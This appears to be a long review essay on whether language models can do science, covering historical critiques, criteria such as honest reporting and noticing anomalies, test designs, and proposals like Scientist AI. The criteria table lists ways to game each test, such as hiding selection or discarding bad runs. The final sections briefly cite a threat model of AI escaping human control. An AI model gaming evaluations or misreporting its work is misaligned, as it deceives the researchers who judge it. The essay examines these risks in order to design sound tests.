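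RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years Whether Large Language Models Can Make New Scientific Discoveries* (2025) describes reinforcement learning as quite different from how language models operate, which suggests that the answer is no. But the commentary opens with o3 and o4-mini, which people called language models even though OpenAI had trained them with a lot of reinforcement learning.

If "language model" means a network trained only to predict text, the sceptic's claim is close to trivial. Hardly anyone proposes such a model as a scientist, and developers have trained all the recent agents in other ways as well. This definition also protects the claim from evidence, because whenever a system succeeded, a sceptic could point to its extra training and call it a different design.

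The claim that no language model could be a scientist becomes testable if "language model" means any network first trained to predict text, whatever training came afterwards. A single success would then refute it. But the definition also needs a limit, or supporters could claim success too easily. If a language model passed every question to Adam's software and reported the answer, its success would show little about language models.

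A fair bet would therefore fix its terms in advance. A sceptic could predict, for instance, that no agent whose main model has fixed weights during the project will complete a particular kind of investigation without human help, however the model was trained beforehand. Bisht and colleagues' prediction could be made about as precise. They expect people to withdraw only from the parts of research where developers have fixed the faults listed in the paper, and they don't expect scale alone to be enough. They would be wrong if developers only made today's models larger and people no longer had to choose the problems or interpret the results. If the larger models had also trained on simulators, one of the changes the paper recommends, both sides could claim the result as support.

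### Two earlier disputes

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) lists things that people said no machine would ever do, such as learn from experience, enjoy strawberries and cream, or do something really new. He replies that people rarely support such claims and seem to reach them by induction. They have seen thousands of machines, all of them ugly and built for a narrow purpose, and conclude that machines have to be like that. He compares this to English children who decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French. He also attributes many of the limits people had noticed to the tiny memories of the machines of the time.

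Turing was right that the machines people have already built are a poor sample of those they could build. That is still a good answer to anyone who infers from a list of failed agents that all agents must fail. It is a weaker answer to Lee, who names a cause and doesn't rely only on examples. Turing also admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments for his own view, and rejecting a bad argument that machines will never succeed gives no reason to think they will succeed soon.

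In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus offered an explanation for the failures of symbolic AI, which represented knowledge as explicit facts and rules, as DENDRAL did. He argued that experts rely mostly on skill and a sense of what matters in a situation, and that nobody can write all of this down as rules. Any rule needs judgement about when to apply it, and if that judgement takes another rule, the second rule needs judgement too.

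Dreyfus was largely right about symbolic programs. The expert systems of the 1980s worked in narrow fields, but they were expensive to maintain and failed on cases their rules didn't cover. AI researchers eventually moved to networks that learn from examples, which can recognise a face or continue a sentence without anyone writing rules for the task. But those networks run on ordinary computers, so the title of his book, *What Computers Can't Do*, was broader than his best argument could support. Dreyfus later considered neural networks more promising than symbolic programs, though he doubted that they would generalise as people do without something like human bodies and needs.

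A reader's comment below Lee's essay compares his argument with Dreyfus's. The commenter thinks language models improve on expert systems because they have practised, but that on a user's own task they do no better than written instructions allow, unless the task gets into the next model's training. This objection is much narrower than Dreyfus's from 1972, because Lee's opponents have to show that a machine can gain more know-how during a project, while Dreyfus's had to show that it could have any at all.

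### Human scientists as physical systems

The most general reply to the claim that artificial systems can never do science is that human scientists are themselves physical systems. Unless their ability to do science depends on something engineers could never reproduce, an artificial system could do it too. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) suggests that if AI scientists succeed, the capacity to reason about the universe may rest on information and computation rather than on "any uniquely biological faculty".

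Jaeger could accept that scientists are physical and still deny that an algorithm could be a scientist, since he thinks organisms do things that no algorithm can fully reproduce. Answering him requires the further assumption that a computer could simulate whatever in a brain matters for science. Many scientists find that plausible, but nobody has proved it. Critics often say that a simulated storm does not make anyone wet. That comparison fits Jaeger's claim about staying alive better than it fits reasoning, because a simulated cell takes in no real food, while a proof found by a simulated mathematician would be a real proof.

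This reply does not answer arguments from accountability either. A perfect copy of a scientist's brain in a computer might do all her work, but journals would still have to decide whether it could sign a paper.

Krenn and Champion (2026), in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, propose turning the conceptual obstacles into engineering goals by translating aims such as understanding, curiosity and surprise into objectives that a computer can calculate and that don't assume a human mind. This would make disagreements more precise, but the objectives might not capture the original aims. For example, one way to give an agent something like curiosity is to reward it for finding situations it predicts badly. An agent trained this way can get stuck watching random noise, which is always hard to predict, whereas a curious person would soon look away.

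If the argument from physical systems is sound, it shows only that an artificial scientist is possible. The Sun shows that nuclear fusion can release enormous amounts of energy, and physicists have understood roughly how since the 1930s. But the Sun's gravity holds its fuel together, and engineers on Earth, who have to find another way, still don't have a commercial fusion power station. Human scientists likewise show that a brain shaped by evolution and taught by other people for decades can do science. They don't show that predicting text can produce science, or that developers are close to finding another way to produce it.

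### From possible to nearly done

Supporters of AI scientists can make the opposite mistake of treating a good reason to think some future system could do science as evidence about current systems. A commenter on *How AI could slow scientific progress*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the essay is about AI much like the language models of July 2025, while AI leaders were making promises about very different future AI. The commenter is right that the essay doesn't refute those promises, but that also means a company can't use them to defend what its product does today.

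*AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* goes too far in this direction. It carefully discusses what would follow "if the success of AI scientists is borne out", but also says, "The capability is there: AI scientists will be developed." That claim needs evidence about particular systems, which the general point about computation can't provide.

Past successes can mislead in a similar way, because a system that gets better at solving clearly defined problems isn't necessarily getting closer to choosing them. Norelli expects artificial scientists to arrive eventually, "just as it did with Go", but Go has fixed rules, and every game ends with a winner. Bisht and colleagues make the same point about AlphaFold, which solved a problem that scientists had stated fifty years earlier and could score clearly.

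Norelli himself retells Lee's thought experiment about how extrapolation goes wrong. A physics student's test scores rise with every textbook she reads, and someone who extended the trend would predict that she would overtake Einstein. But when she starts her doctorate, the textbooks have little left to teach her, and she has to produce ideas that aren't in them. Her scores were an accurate measure only of how well she learned existing physics.

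Turing forecast that within about fifty years, computers with a memory of around a billion binary digits would play his imitation game so well that an average questioner would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the machine after five minutes. Ordinary computers had that much memory by 2000, but no program could hold such a conversation reliably. Turing was right that more memory was needed and that the machines were possible, but the programming took much longer than he expected.

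Progress can also stop for reasons that have little to do with what is possible. *Quo Vadis?* (2026) lists a shortage of good training data, regulation, and AI companies' voluntary restrictions. If nobody has built an AI scientist by 2050, one of these might be the cause.

King thinks machines can already do the individual parts of science and that the remaining problem is integrating them. He describes progress towards automating Nobel-quality discoveries by 2050 as ahead of schedule. But integration may be most of the work. If a system gets each of the six steps in a cycle of inquiry right 90 per cent of the time, and its errors are independent and uncaught, it will complete the whole cycle correctly only 53 per cent of the time (0.9⁶). To complete ten cycles in a row without a mistake 90 per cent of the time, it would need to get each step right about 99.8 per cent of the time. Human scientists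 aren't nearly that reliable, but they manage because they later notice many of their mistakes and go back to correct them, which present agents do badly.

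## What a scientist-like model would have to do, and how to test it

Testing whether a model is scientist-like requires agreement on what the term means. Here, it means that the model meets the criteria for doing science and doesn't merely produce results that look right. Philosophers and AI researchers have proposed several sets of criteria, but few include a threshold for passing.

### Understanding

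Krenn, Pollice and colleagues (2022), in *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence*, imagine an oracle that correctly predicts the outcome of every particle physics experiment and every chemical reaction. Scientists would use it all the time, but they would still want to know why its predictions came true. To say what the oracle leaves out, Krenn and colleagues borrow a definition from the philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks. It has two parts:

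1. A phenomenon can be understood if there is an intelligible theory of it.
2. A theory is intelligible to scientists, in a given context, if they can recognise its characteristic consequences qualitatively, without exact calculations.

For example, someone who thinks of a gas as a crowd of moving molecules can see, without calculating anything, that heating a sealed tin will raise the pressure inside, because the molecules will hit the walls harder and more often. By the same standard, a chemist who finds a superb battery material but can't apply the reason for its success to any other material has made a discovery without understanding it.

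Krenn and colleagues asked dozens of scientists how computers had helped them to understand something new. Some had used a computer like a microscope, to see what they couldn't measure, and others had used it as a source of ideas. Krenn and colleagues found no case, in the scientists' answers or in the literature, in which the computer itself had understood something new. They suggest two conditions, either of which would be enough to show understanding. The machine could recognise the qualitative consequences of a theory without exact computation and use them in a new context, or it could pass its understanding on to a human expert.

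They also describe a test modelled on Turing's imitation game. A teacher, who may be a person or a machine, explains a theory to a human student, and a referee then questions the two separately. If the referee finds their explanations equally good over a range of non-trivial cases, the teacher has understood the theory. The referee has to question the teacher as well as the student because a good textbook can also pass on understanding but can't answer new questions. The test also needs a minimum standard, since a teacher and student who were equally confused would be hard to tell apart.

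Krenn and Champion admit that this test doesn't scale, because every trial needs people, and they find "without exact calculations" hard to apply to a computer. The 2022 paper also assumes that a machine with real understanding could always explain to people what it understands. Krenn and two physicists used AI algorithms to design more than a dozen gravitational-wave detectors that should, in theory, be more sensitive than existing designs. After half a year of analysis, the physicists could calculate that the designs worked but still couldn't see why. Nobody claims that the algorithms understood the designs, but the physicists' difficulty makes the assumption less certain.

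### Curiosity, communication and prizes

In their essay, Krenn and Champion ask ten questions about understanding, motivation, curiosity, surprise, interest, creativity, novelty, how machines could teach people, whether machines could improve the rules of science, and what role people would have left. These are research questions and don't set a standard that a model must meet, but some lead to quantities a computer can calculate.

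Surprise has two common measures. If a model gives an observation x the probability p(x), the surprisal of x is −log₂ p(x). Bayesian surprise instead measures how much x changes the model's beliefs about its hypotheses h:

Σ p(h | x) log₂ [p(h | x) / p(h)].

Each toss of a fair coin has a surprisal of one bit. But for someone who already knows the coin is fair, each toss has zero Bayesian surprise, because she learns nothing about the coin from it. Bayesian surprise is therefore the better guide to which results deserve attention, although it depends on considering the right hypotheses.

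Interest is harder to measure. More than 100 research group leaders in Germany's Max Planck Society helped Krenn's group rate over 4,000 AI-generated ideas. Krenn and Champion say they still can't explain what makes an idea interesting.

Norelli puts communication first. He built a program that taught itself the board game Othello well enough to play a former world champion, but it couldn't explain anything it had learned. He then tested systems on a simplified version of Zendo, a game in which players work out a secret rule from examples. One neural network used 32 labelled examples to classify new ones directly. It got 89.5 per cent of them right, but the rule that best matched its answers was the correct one in only 18 per cent of games. A system that proposed rules and checked them against the examples scored 98.4 and 81 per cent on the same two measures. Comparing only their predictions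 would have understated the difference between the two systems.

Hiroaki Kitano, a systems biologist, set a far more ambitious standard with his Nobel Turing Challenge, which is to build an AI system by 2050 that does top-level research with a high degree of autonomy, makes some discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize, and can't be distinguished from the best human scientists by the quality of its work. This gives engineers something to aim at, but it is a poor test of whether a system is a scientist, because almost every human scientist would fail it and prize committees may take decades to decide.

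### Nine criteria

These proposals and the failures of current agents suggest the following list of requirements. It leaves out motives, because a chemist who works for her salary may do the same experiments as one who works out of curiosity.

| Criterion | Test | What would count as passing | How to game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a worthwhile question | The model proposes questions from papers up to a certain date, and examiners see what came of them later | Its questions turn out as well as those of specialists at that date | Follow fashion, or remember what happened next |
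| Form rival hypotheses | Examiners supply data that fit several explanations | The true explanation is on a short list, and the others predict different results | Reword one idea several times |
| Design a test that could refute the favourite | The model chooses among experiments on a limited budget | It mostly picks experiments on which the rivals disagree by more than the measurement error | Add a feeble rival that any result would refute |
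| Revise on the result | Examiners supply weak and strong evidence, for and against | Confidence moves in the right direction by about the right amount | State sensible confidences and ignore them when acting |
| Notice anomalies | Examiners plant a real effect in some runs and an instrument fault in others, without saying so | The model investigates both, tells them apart, and raises few false alarms in clean runs | Flag everything |
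| Learn across the investigation | The model solves a series of related problems, and a fresh copy attempts only the last ones | The experienced copy needs clearly fewer experiments | Store answers to problems that come up again |
| Explain so that others can use it | Specialists read the explanation, then solve new problems without the model | They do better than specialists who saw only the model's predictions | Coach them for the expected questions |
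| Report honestly | Auditors compare the paper with complete logs | Every claim matches the right run, and the paper mentions the failures and any selection | Do the selecting where nobody keeps a log |
| Do all this reliably | Examiners repeat the tests on fresh problems and count every attempt | The success rate reaches a level fixed in advance, based on the cost of a mistake | Discard bad runs as technical faults |

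The test for choosing questions is the least familiar. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) proposes scoring a question by what scientists later did with it. Usually, people or language models rate the question instead, but as *Evidence-Based Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) notes, a panel of contemporaries can only predict how valuable a question will be.

Later activity is a more objective measure, but it also favors fashionable questions. For example, a backtest that ended in 1983 would have given a low score to the question behind Alan Mackay's neglected work on patterns that never repeat. Examiners could reduce this bias by scoring the same questions after two years and again after twenty, though they would need questions at least twenty years old.

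### A hidden law and a planted anomaly

A simulated world makes several of these tests practical, because the examiner knows the true law and can change it. *SciGame* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs of such worlds with the same inputs and kinds of measurement. One world follows a law from the scientific literature, and the other follows an altered version of it. In one version of the game, the agent chooses its own experiments. Before each one, it must state at least two hypotheses, say how confident it is in each, and predict the result under each.

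The most recent laws came from papers published between 30 April and 15 September 2026, so the models were unlikely to have seen them in training. GPT-6 Astra recovered the exact formula of altered versions of these laws in 12 of 72 runs (16.7 per cent) when it chose its own experiments, and in 9.7 per cent when it had to use four measurements chosen in advance. Some weaker models did worse when they chose their own experiments than when they used the preset measurements. On altered versions of famous laws, the best result with self-chosen experiments was one run in 60 (1.7 per cent).

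The nine models averaged 58.6 per cent on the unaltered famous laws from only four measurements. Four points are rarely enough to determine a formula, so the models were probably recognising laws they already knew. An exact formula is a hard standard, though, and a human baseline would help show how hard it is.

Zhao and colleagues score the final predictions, the formula and the explanation. Their simulator gives exact readings, unlike real instruments. A small invented world with noisy readings can show how an examiner might also score the investigation.

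Two beads push each other apart. The true force at distance r is 100/r, but the agent will probably expect 100/r², by analogy with electric charges. Readings have a standard error of 10. The beads come in four colours, and colour makes no difference except that two green beads repel each other with half the usual force, 50/r. The instructions mention the colours but not the exception.

**Choosing an experiment.** Both laws predict 100 at r = 1, so a measurement there can't distinguish them. The gap between their predictions is 100(1/r − 1/r²), which is largest at r = 2, where the true law predicts 50 and the familiar one predicts 25. The expected weight of evidence from one reading grows with the square of the gap, so the examiner can score a choice as (gap/25)². The score is 1 for r = 2, 0.56 for r = 4 and 0.13 for r = 10.

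**Revising.** Suppose the agent starts out 90 per cent confident in the familiar law, and two red beads at r = 2 give a reading of 50. If errors follow the usual bell curve, that reading is

e^(25² / (2 × 10²)) ≈ 23

times as likely under the true law. The odds on the true law go from 1 to 9 against to about 2.5 to 1 in favour, so the agent's confidence in it should rise from 10 to 72 per cent. A second reading of 50 should take it to 98 per cent. An agent that stays at 10 per cent has ignored the evidence, and one that jumps to 100 after a single reading has overreacted. The examiner can score the distance between the stated confidence and the calculated one.

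**Noticing the anomaly.** Two green beads at r = 2 give about 25, as the familiar law predicts. An agent attached to that law could accept the green reading and dismiss the red one as a mistake. A careful agent would measure the green beads again at r = 1, where the familiar law predicts 100 and a halved force predicts 50. Credit should go to the follow-up experiment, because it is easy to say that a reading looks odd.

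**The final answer.** Zhao and colleagues score predictions on unseen cases as

S = 1 / (1 + ē),

where ē is the average error in units of the allowed tolerance. Say the tolerance is 10 per cent of the true force and a quarter of the unseen cases are green pairs. An agent that found the law but missed the exception would be exactly right on three-quarters of the cases and wrong by ten tolerances on the rest. Then ē is 2.5 and S is only 0.29. An agent that guessed everything correctly without a useful experiment would score 1, so the examiner should report the four scores separately.

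Developers could game this test by training a model on thousands of similar worlds until it expected one odd colour every time. The examiner would have to vary the anomaly, leave it out of some worlds, and make the familiar law true in others, so that an agent would fail if it always rejected the textbook answer.

Examiners can do something similar with real data. *Autonomous Scientific Discovery via Iterative Meta-Reflection* (2026) describes reversing five well-known ecological relationships in a data set to catch systems that report remembered findings instead of what the data show. The language model kept proposing hypotheses from memory, but a check against held-out data rejected most of its proposals, and those that survived followed the altered data. A system can therefore pass this test even if its language model relies heavily on prior knowledge.

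### Rediscovering the past

In a historical cut-off test, developers train a model only on texts written before a discovery and see whether it makes that discovery. The test is meant to involve a real discovery while giving evaluators a known answer to check against. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained on what people knew in 1911 could find general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

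Parts of the idea are older. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* traces it to Don Swanson's work in the 1980s, which combined published findings to anticipate results that others later confirmed. *"Turing Tests" For An AI Scientist* (2024) proposes testing whether an agent can discover from observations of the night sky that the planets orbit the Sun. It forbids training the agent on human knowledge, which rules out language models. Copernicus would not have met this condition either, because he learned astronomy from books.

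Hassabis's version is fairer, but the criterion for passing has to be chosen carefully. By 1911 physicists had special relativity, the mathematics of curved spaces, and the unexplained observation that Mercury's orbit drifts about 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory allows (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). Getting that number right wouldn't be enough to pass, because a model could have copied a formula published in 1898 by Paul Gerber, a German schoolteacher. His formula gives the correct figure, but he based it on an unsound theory.

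The bending of starlight by the Sun would be a better check. In 1911 Einstein calculated an angle of 2GM/(c²R), or about 0.9 arcseconds, where G is the gravitational constant, M and R are the Sun's mass and radius, and c is the speed of light. General relativity doubles the angle to 4GM/(c²R), or about 1.75 arcseconds. A model that only repeated its training text would give the smaller number.

Krenn and colleagues doubt that rediscovering a known result shows that a model can find anything new, because people who know the answer may build hints into the code or the data. For instance, asking a model whether gravity might be a property of space gives away much of the answer.

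Several groups have now trained models on old texts. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe a model with 13 billion weights, trained on English writing from before 1931. They suggest testing whether such a model could arrive at later inventions, such as Igor Sikorsky's helicopter patent of 1935 or Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers, but they report no results from this test. They did test such models on writing Python, a programming language from the 1990s. Given a few examples, the models could write some correct programs, but each was either one line long or a small change to an example. In the best case, given a program that encoded a message by shifting each letter forward, the model wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus.

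In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 7 billion weights on text up to 1913. It got 27.9 per cent on a set of hard school science questions, where guessing would get about 25 per cent. The model Talkie got 35.6 per cent. If either model failed to discover general relativity, we could conclude very little about language models in general.

Old text is also scarce. Luo and colleagues had 54 billion tokens. Levine and colleagues had 260 billion and think they could collect over a trillion, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. Such a model would still be far less capable than the agents that have failed at open research questions.

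### Keeping the future out

Even a small amount of later information in the training data can spoil the test. Old books can contain it because libraries add stamps and catalogue notes, and editors add introductions. One model trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875 sometimes wrote "Digitized by Google". Talkie could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and had some information about the Second World War. Text-recognition software and later training can also introduce modern facts. Levine and colleagues used a current Claude model to grade talkie's answers, and they accept that this made talkie's behaviour less true to the period.

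Luo and colleagues were stricter. When they trained their model to follow instructions, they allowed only answers whose words came from a pre-1914 document, apart from a short list of words such as "the". To look for leaks, they measured the probability the model assigned to short descriptions of events from 1700 to 2025. The probability fell for events after the cut-off, while that of an ordinary modern model stayed fairly flat. This is a good check on whether the cut-off worked overall, but it could easily miss a single leaked footnote about curved space.

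Telling a modern model to forget everything after a certain year would be much cheaper. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) reports that such prompting was unconvincing. Depending on the model, up to 20 per cent of answers included disclaimers, such as that the writer was not familiar with something "as of 1914". A model can only write that if it knows about the thing. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) tests better prompts, but even a perfect prompt would only stop the model from mentioning later knowledge, which could still guide its reasoning.

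Another way to test a model is to disguise the discovery. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) reports a test in which a 20-billion-parameter model was given pairs of rival theories and asked which one reinterpreted the evidence. One pair was Einstein's relativity and Lorentz's ether theory, and another was quasicrystals and Pauling's twinned crystals. The model chose correctly in 87 per cent of trials when it could see the names, but in 48 per cent when everything was renamed, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. On the quasicrystal pair alone, its score fell from 100 to 50 per cent.

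The model was therefore relying mostly on memory rather than judgement, though this test covered only a fairly small model and five pairs of theories. The exception was relativity, which the model still got right every time because it could recognise the expression (1 − v²)^(−1/2) whatever letters were used, so famous discoveries may be too recognisable to disguise.

Examiners can also test a current model on a discovery more recent than its training data. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, suggests seeing whether the model begins to ask the right questions about such a discovery. This method works with the strongest models, but the discoveries are usually smaller, and earlier talks or drafts may have already revealed them.

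*Reconstruction* (2026) describes a version of the test that examiners can run on many papers, in which a model tries to recover a paper's main idea from the earlier works the paper cites. But the list of references is a large hint, because somebody who already had the idea chose those works, and picking them out of the whole literature was part of the discovery.

### Which criteria are necessary

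Three of the nine criteria are necessary for any complete empirical investigation: a hypothesis with consequences, a test that could count against that hypothesis, and a conclusion that depends on the result. Without these, a system might still be a very useful source of answers, but it wouldn't be investigating anything. The requirement for rival hypotheses is weaker than it appears in the table, because "there is no effect" can serve as the rival.

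A scientist must report honestly if other people are going to rely on the work. An automated scientist must also choose its own question, although many human scientists work on one that a supervisor chose.

The remaining criteria are matters of degree. Every scientist misses some anomalies, and no sharp line separates reliable researchers from unreliable ones. Systems can learn more or less during a project, although one that learned nothing would struggle with any investigation of more than a few steps. Explanations can also be partial. A model that gave people a correct law they could use, but no feeling for why it held, would provide more than an oracle does but less than Krenn and colleagues want.

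Good scientists fail some of the stricter criteria. Joseph Priestley isolated oxygen in 1774, then spent the rest of his life defending phlogiston, the theory that oxygen helped overturn. Robert Millikan, who won a Nobel Prize partly for measuring the charge of the electron, wrote in 1913 that the 58 oil drops in his paper were not a selected group, but his notebooks record many others. Theorists often leave experiments to other people. No scientist meets every criterion every time, so it would be unreasonable to demand that of a model.

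### One scientist or all of science

Priestley's stubbornness did limited harm because other chemists disagreed with him. Science can work well with members who are biased, forgetful or bad at explaining, as long as they have different faults and can check one another. So a model that compares well with an individual scientist may still compare badly with science as a whole. In Li and colleagues' study, for example, single models did at least as well as single people, but pooling predictions helped the models less.

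If 100 researchers each have an independent 2 per cent chance of solving a problem, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent. If 100 copies of a model each have the same 2 per cent chance but always succeed or fail together, the chance that at least one succeeds is still only 2 per cent. The chance for real copies would fall somewhere between these two figures and is worth measuring.

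The historical cut-off test mixes up comparing a model with an individual scientist and comparing it with the whole profession. Only one of thousands of physicists came up with general relativity, and the others were scientists too, so a model that failed to find the theory could still count as a scientist. But if a company claimed that its model could replace physicists altogether, the model would have to make discoveries of that kind at least as often as physicists do.

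Whether an insight is new also depends on who already knows it. Krenn and colleagues point out that an insight can be new to one scientist, to her field, or to everyone. A model that independently worked out a result already published in an obscure journal would show the ability of a good scientist but add little to science.

A system meant to replace a whole research community would need its own tests. Krenn and Champion suggest using simulated worlds to compare how much different rules for doing science help discovery. They warn that the winning rules might exploit the way success is measured. One such test would be to plant a false but well-presented result in the shared records of a large group of agents and count how many rounds of research they need to find and remove it. The group would also have to keep true results that looked just as suspicious, because otherwise it could pass by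 throwing out everything surprising.

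## Designs proposed for a scientist-like model

Today's agents use the same language model to think up explanations and to judge how well the evidence supports them. Most designs for a more scientist-like model separate these jobs, as DENDRAL did with its generator and testing program. The designs differ in what does the judging and in how much of the language model they keep.

### A record of beliefs

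Bisht and colleagues think an AI scientist needs a persistent epistemic state, meaning an explicit record of its hypotheses and its confidence in each, which it updates throughout an investigation. The notes that agents already keep are not enough, because a sentence such as "the oxidant probably helps" stays the same when a new result comes in.

The record could be a Bayesian network, a diagram whose nodes stand for hypotheses and observations and whose arrows show which depend on which. A new result changes the probability of every hypothesis connected to it. Several agents could work on the same network at once, updating its probabilities and adding nodes.

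The connections are useful when a result has more than one possible cause. Suppose an electrolyte gives a low conductivity reading if the material is bad, its contact with the electrodes is bad, or both. Before the test, the agent assigns a probability of 50 per cent to a bad material and 20 per cent to a bad contact. After a low reading, these rise to 83 and 33 per cent. If someone then finds that the contact was bad, the probability of a bad material falls back to 50 per cent, because the bad contact fully explains the reading.

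The agent can also use its record to choose the next experiment. It calculates the expected information gain, which is how much a result will reduce its uncertainty on average. For an experiment that comes out either positive or negative, this is

I = H(p) − Σ P(h) H(pₕ),

where P(h) is the probability of hypothesis h, pₕ is the chance of a positive result if h is true, and p is the overall chance of a positive result. The function H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q) measures uncertainty in bits.

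Take two hypotheses that the agent considers equally likely, and two experiments.

| Experiment | Chance of a positive result under hypothesis 1 | Chance under hypothesis 2 | Expected information |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.40 bits |
| B | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.01 bits |

For experiment A, the overall chance of a positive result is 0.55, which leaves 0.99 bits of uncertainty about the outcome. An agent that already knew which hypothesis was true would still have 0.60 bits of uncertainty on average. The difference, 0.40 bits, is how much the agent can expect to learn about the hypotheses from the outcome. A positive result raises the probability of hypothesis 1 from 0.5 to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.2), or 0.82, and a negative one lowers it to 0.11.

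The agent would have to run experiment B more than 40 times to expect as much information as from one run of experiment A. It might still choose B if A took a month and B took a minute, so a practical system would divide the expected information by the time each experiment takes.

The method is seriously limited because it only compares hypotheses already in the record. Suppose a result had a probability of 0.01 under hypothesis 1 and 0.02 under hypothesis 2. The calculation raises the probability of hypothesis 2 to 0.67, even though the result was unlikely under both. The result's surprisal is about 6 bits, but its Bayesian surprise is only 0.08 bits. A gap like this is a warning that both hypotheses may be wrong, but it isn't proof, since any sufficiently detailed result is improbable.

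One remedy is to reserve some probability, say 5 per cent, for "something else", but nobody can say how probable a result is under an explanation that nobody has thought of. A guess of 0.3 would raise the probability of "something else" to 51 per cent after the strange result, while a guess of 0.02 would raise it only to 7 per cent. Either way, the agent would still have to generate the new explanation. Bisht and colleagues want the system to add hypotheses when it meets an anomaly, but they leave open how it would generate them.

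A language model would probably supply the new hypotheses, so this design builds on language models instead of replacing them. The model would probably also supply the probabilities, which is the design's main weakness, because exact arithmetic makes a bad guess look more trustworthy. If the model estimates that experiment A comes out positive 20 per cent of the time under hypothesis 2, but a contaminated reagent raises the true rate to 80 per cent, a positive result should raise the probability of hypothesis 1 only to 0.53, but the record would show 0.82. After three positive results, the record would show 0.99 when the correct figure was 0.59.

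Adam's software revised the probabilities of its hypotheses, but people had encoded the biology it used to do so. Albert, a more recent system from the British research agency ARIA, has some of the other parts. ARIA's *An AI Scientist Benchmark* (2026) describes it as a group of agents that uses a set of laboratory tools to try to discover the laws governing what it observes. Albert keeps a knowledge base and a raw log of everything it does. One agent makes the first observations. Another reads the records and proposes several hypotheses, some riskier than others, with experiments to test them. A third, the Director, chooses the most useful hypothesis to test next. The design proposed by Bisht and colleagues would make that choice by calculating expected information.

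### Learning to propose rules

Norelli worked on how a model could come up with a hypothesis, which a record of beliefs leaves out. He calls his systems Critical Rationalist Networks, after Karl Popper's view that science advances by making conjectures and trying to refute them.

He tested them in Odeen, a tiny artificial universe based on the game Zendo. Its objects are short rows of coloured shapes. Each phenomenon is a secret rule that only some rows satisfy, such as "exactly one red block". The system learns from a kind of science book. Each entry gives a rule in Odeen's language, whose words are never explained to the system, and some rows labelled as satisfying the rule or not.

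The design uses two small transformers, trained from scratch:

1. The conjecture generator reads labelled rows and writes rules that might explain them.
2. The interpreter reads a rule and a row and predicts whether the row obeys the rule.

For a new phenomenon, the system receives 32 labelled rows but no rule. The generator proposes many rules, and the interpreter applies each to the 32 rows. The system keeps the rule that best matches the labels and uses it to classify new rows. It found the correct rule far more often than a network that classified rows directly. Norelli also found that the system learned from less data and improved when the generator proposed more rules.

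Even when the system missed the exact rule, it often classified new rows well with a slightly wrong one, perhaps partly because 32 examples are too few to rule out a nearly correct rule. If the examples are a random sample, a wrong rule that agrees with the true one on 90 per cent of rows has only a 3 per cent chance of fitting all 32 (0.9³²), but one that agrees on 99 per cent of rows has a 72 per cent chance. To tell such rules apart, a scientist would look for a row on which they disagree, but this system could not choose its own examples.

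When programmers build a machine to search for rules, they usually write its interpreter themselves. Norelli thinks an artificial scientist has to learn its interpreter, because scientists change their language as they make discoveries. The word "crystal", for example, came to cover materials that its old definition excluded.

Odeen doesn't test that kind of change, though. Every new rule uses the same small language as the rules in the science book, so a correct explanation can always be stated in words the system has already seen. A scientist who meets something strange has no such guarantee, and no book of solved problems that she knows to be correct.

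Critical Rationalist Networks replace the general-purpose language model with much smaller networks, but the method doesn't require them. The system that found a new rule for bin packing also proposed and checked rules, but it used a language model as the generator and ordinary software in place of the interpreter.

### Scientist AI

The most ambitious of these designs is mainly meant to make AI safe. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, argues that an AI system can escape human control only if it combines intelligence, the means to act and goals of its own. The paper proposes Scientist AI, a highly intelligent system that would have no goals and could only answer questions.

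The system has two parts. A world model generates theories that might explain the data, and an inference machine uses those theories to answer questions. The world model gives each theory T a weight based on how well it predicts the data D and how briefly it can be stated:

P(T | D) ∝ P(D | T) · 2^(−L),

where L is the length of the theory in bits. A theory that takes ten more bits to state must therefore make the data 1,024 times as probable to earn the same weight. The inference machine then averages the predictions of all the theories according to their weights.

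If two equally good theories put the chance that a drug is harmful at 80 and 2 per cent, the answer is their average, 41 per cent. A network trained in the usual way might report only one theory's prediction. The paper also suggests training the world model to produce theories in proportion to their weights, instead of always producing the best one. A theory with a tenth of the total weight would then appear a tenth of the time. This training would counteract the narrowing of outputs that preference optimisation can cause.

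The design separates the world model from the inference machine because a theory is often much simpler than its consequences. The rules of Go fit on a page of code, but playing well takes a large neural network. AlphaGo could learn from games it generated itself because it knew the rules. Similarly, a good world model could generate as much practice data as the inference machine needed, so the system might need far less real data than a language model does.

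A preference for short theories initially counts against a new framework, because a new concept takes many bits to define in the old vocabulary, but data can overcome this quite quickly. If a new framework takes 200 extra bits to state, 200 independent results that are each twice as probable under it make up the difference. Finding the framework among all the theories of that length is much harder. According to the paper, researchers have tried the proposed training methods only on short theories in particular domains, using networks much smaller than today's leading models.

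### Claims and facts

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) give a more detailed version in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. Before training, software would convert text into statements and mark each as a fact or only a claim. It could record a laboratory reading or a checked proof as a fact. It would record a sentence from a textbook as "this author wrote that crystals can't have fivefold symmetry", leaving open whether they can.

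A network called the Predictor learns to estimate the probability of such statements. Another, the Explainer, generates further statements that might help explain the evidence, and the Predictor estimates their probability too. Whenever someone has made a claim, its truth must be one of the possible explanations for why they made it. The system could therefore learn what crystallographers believed in 1982 without treating it as true.

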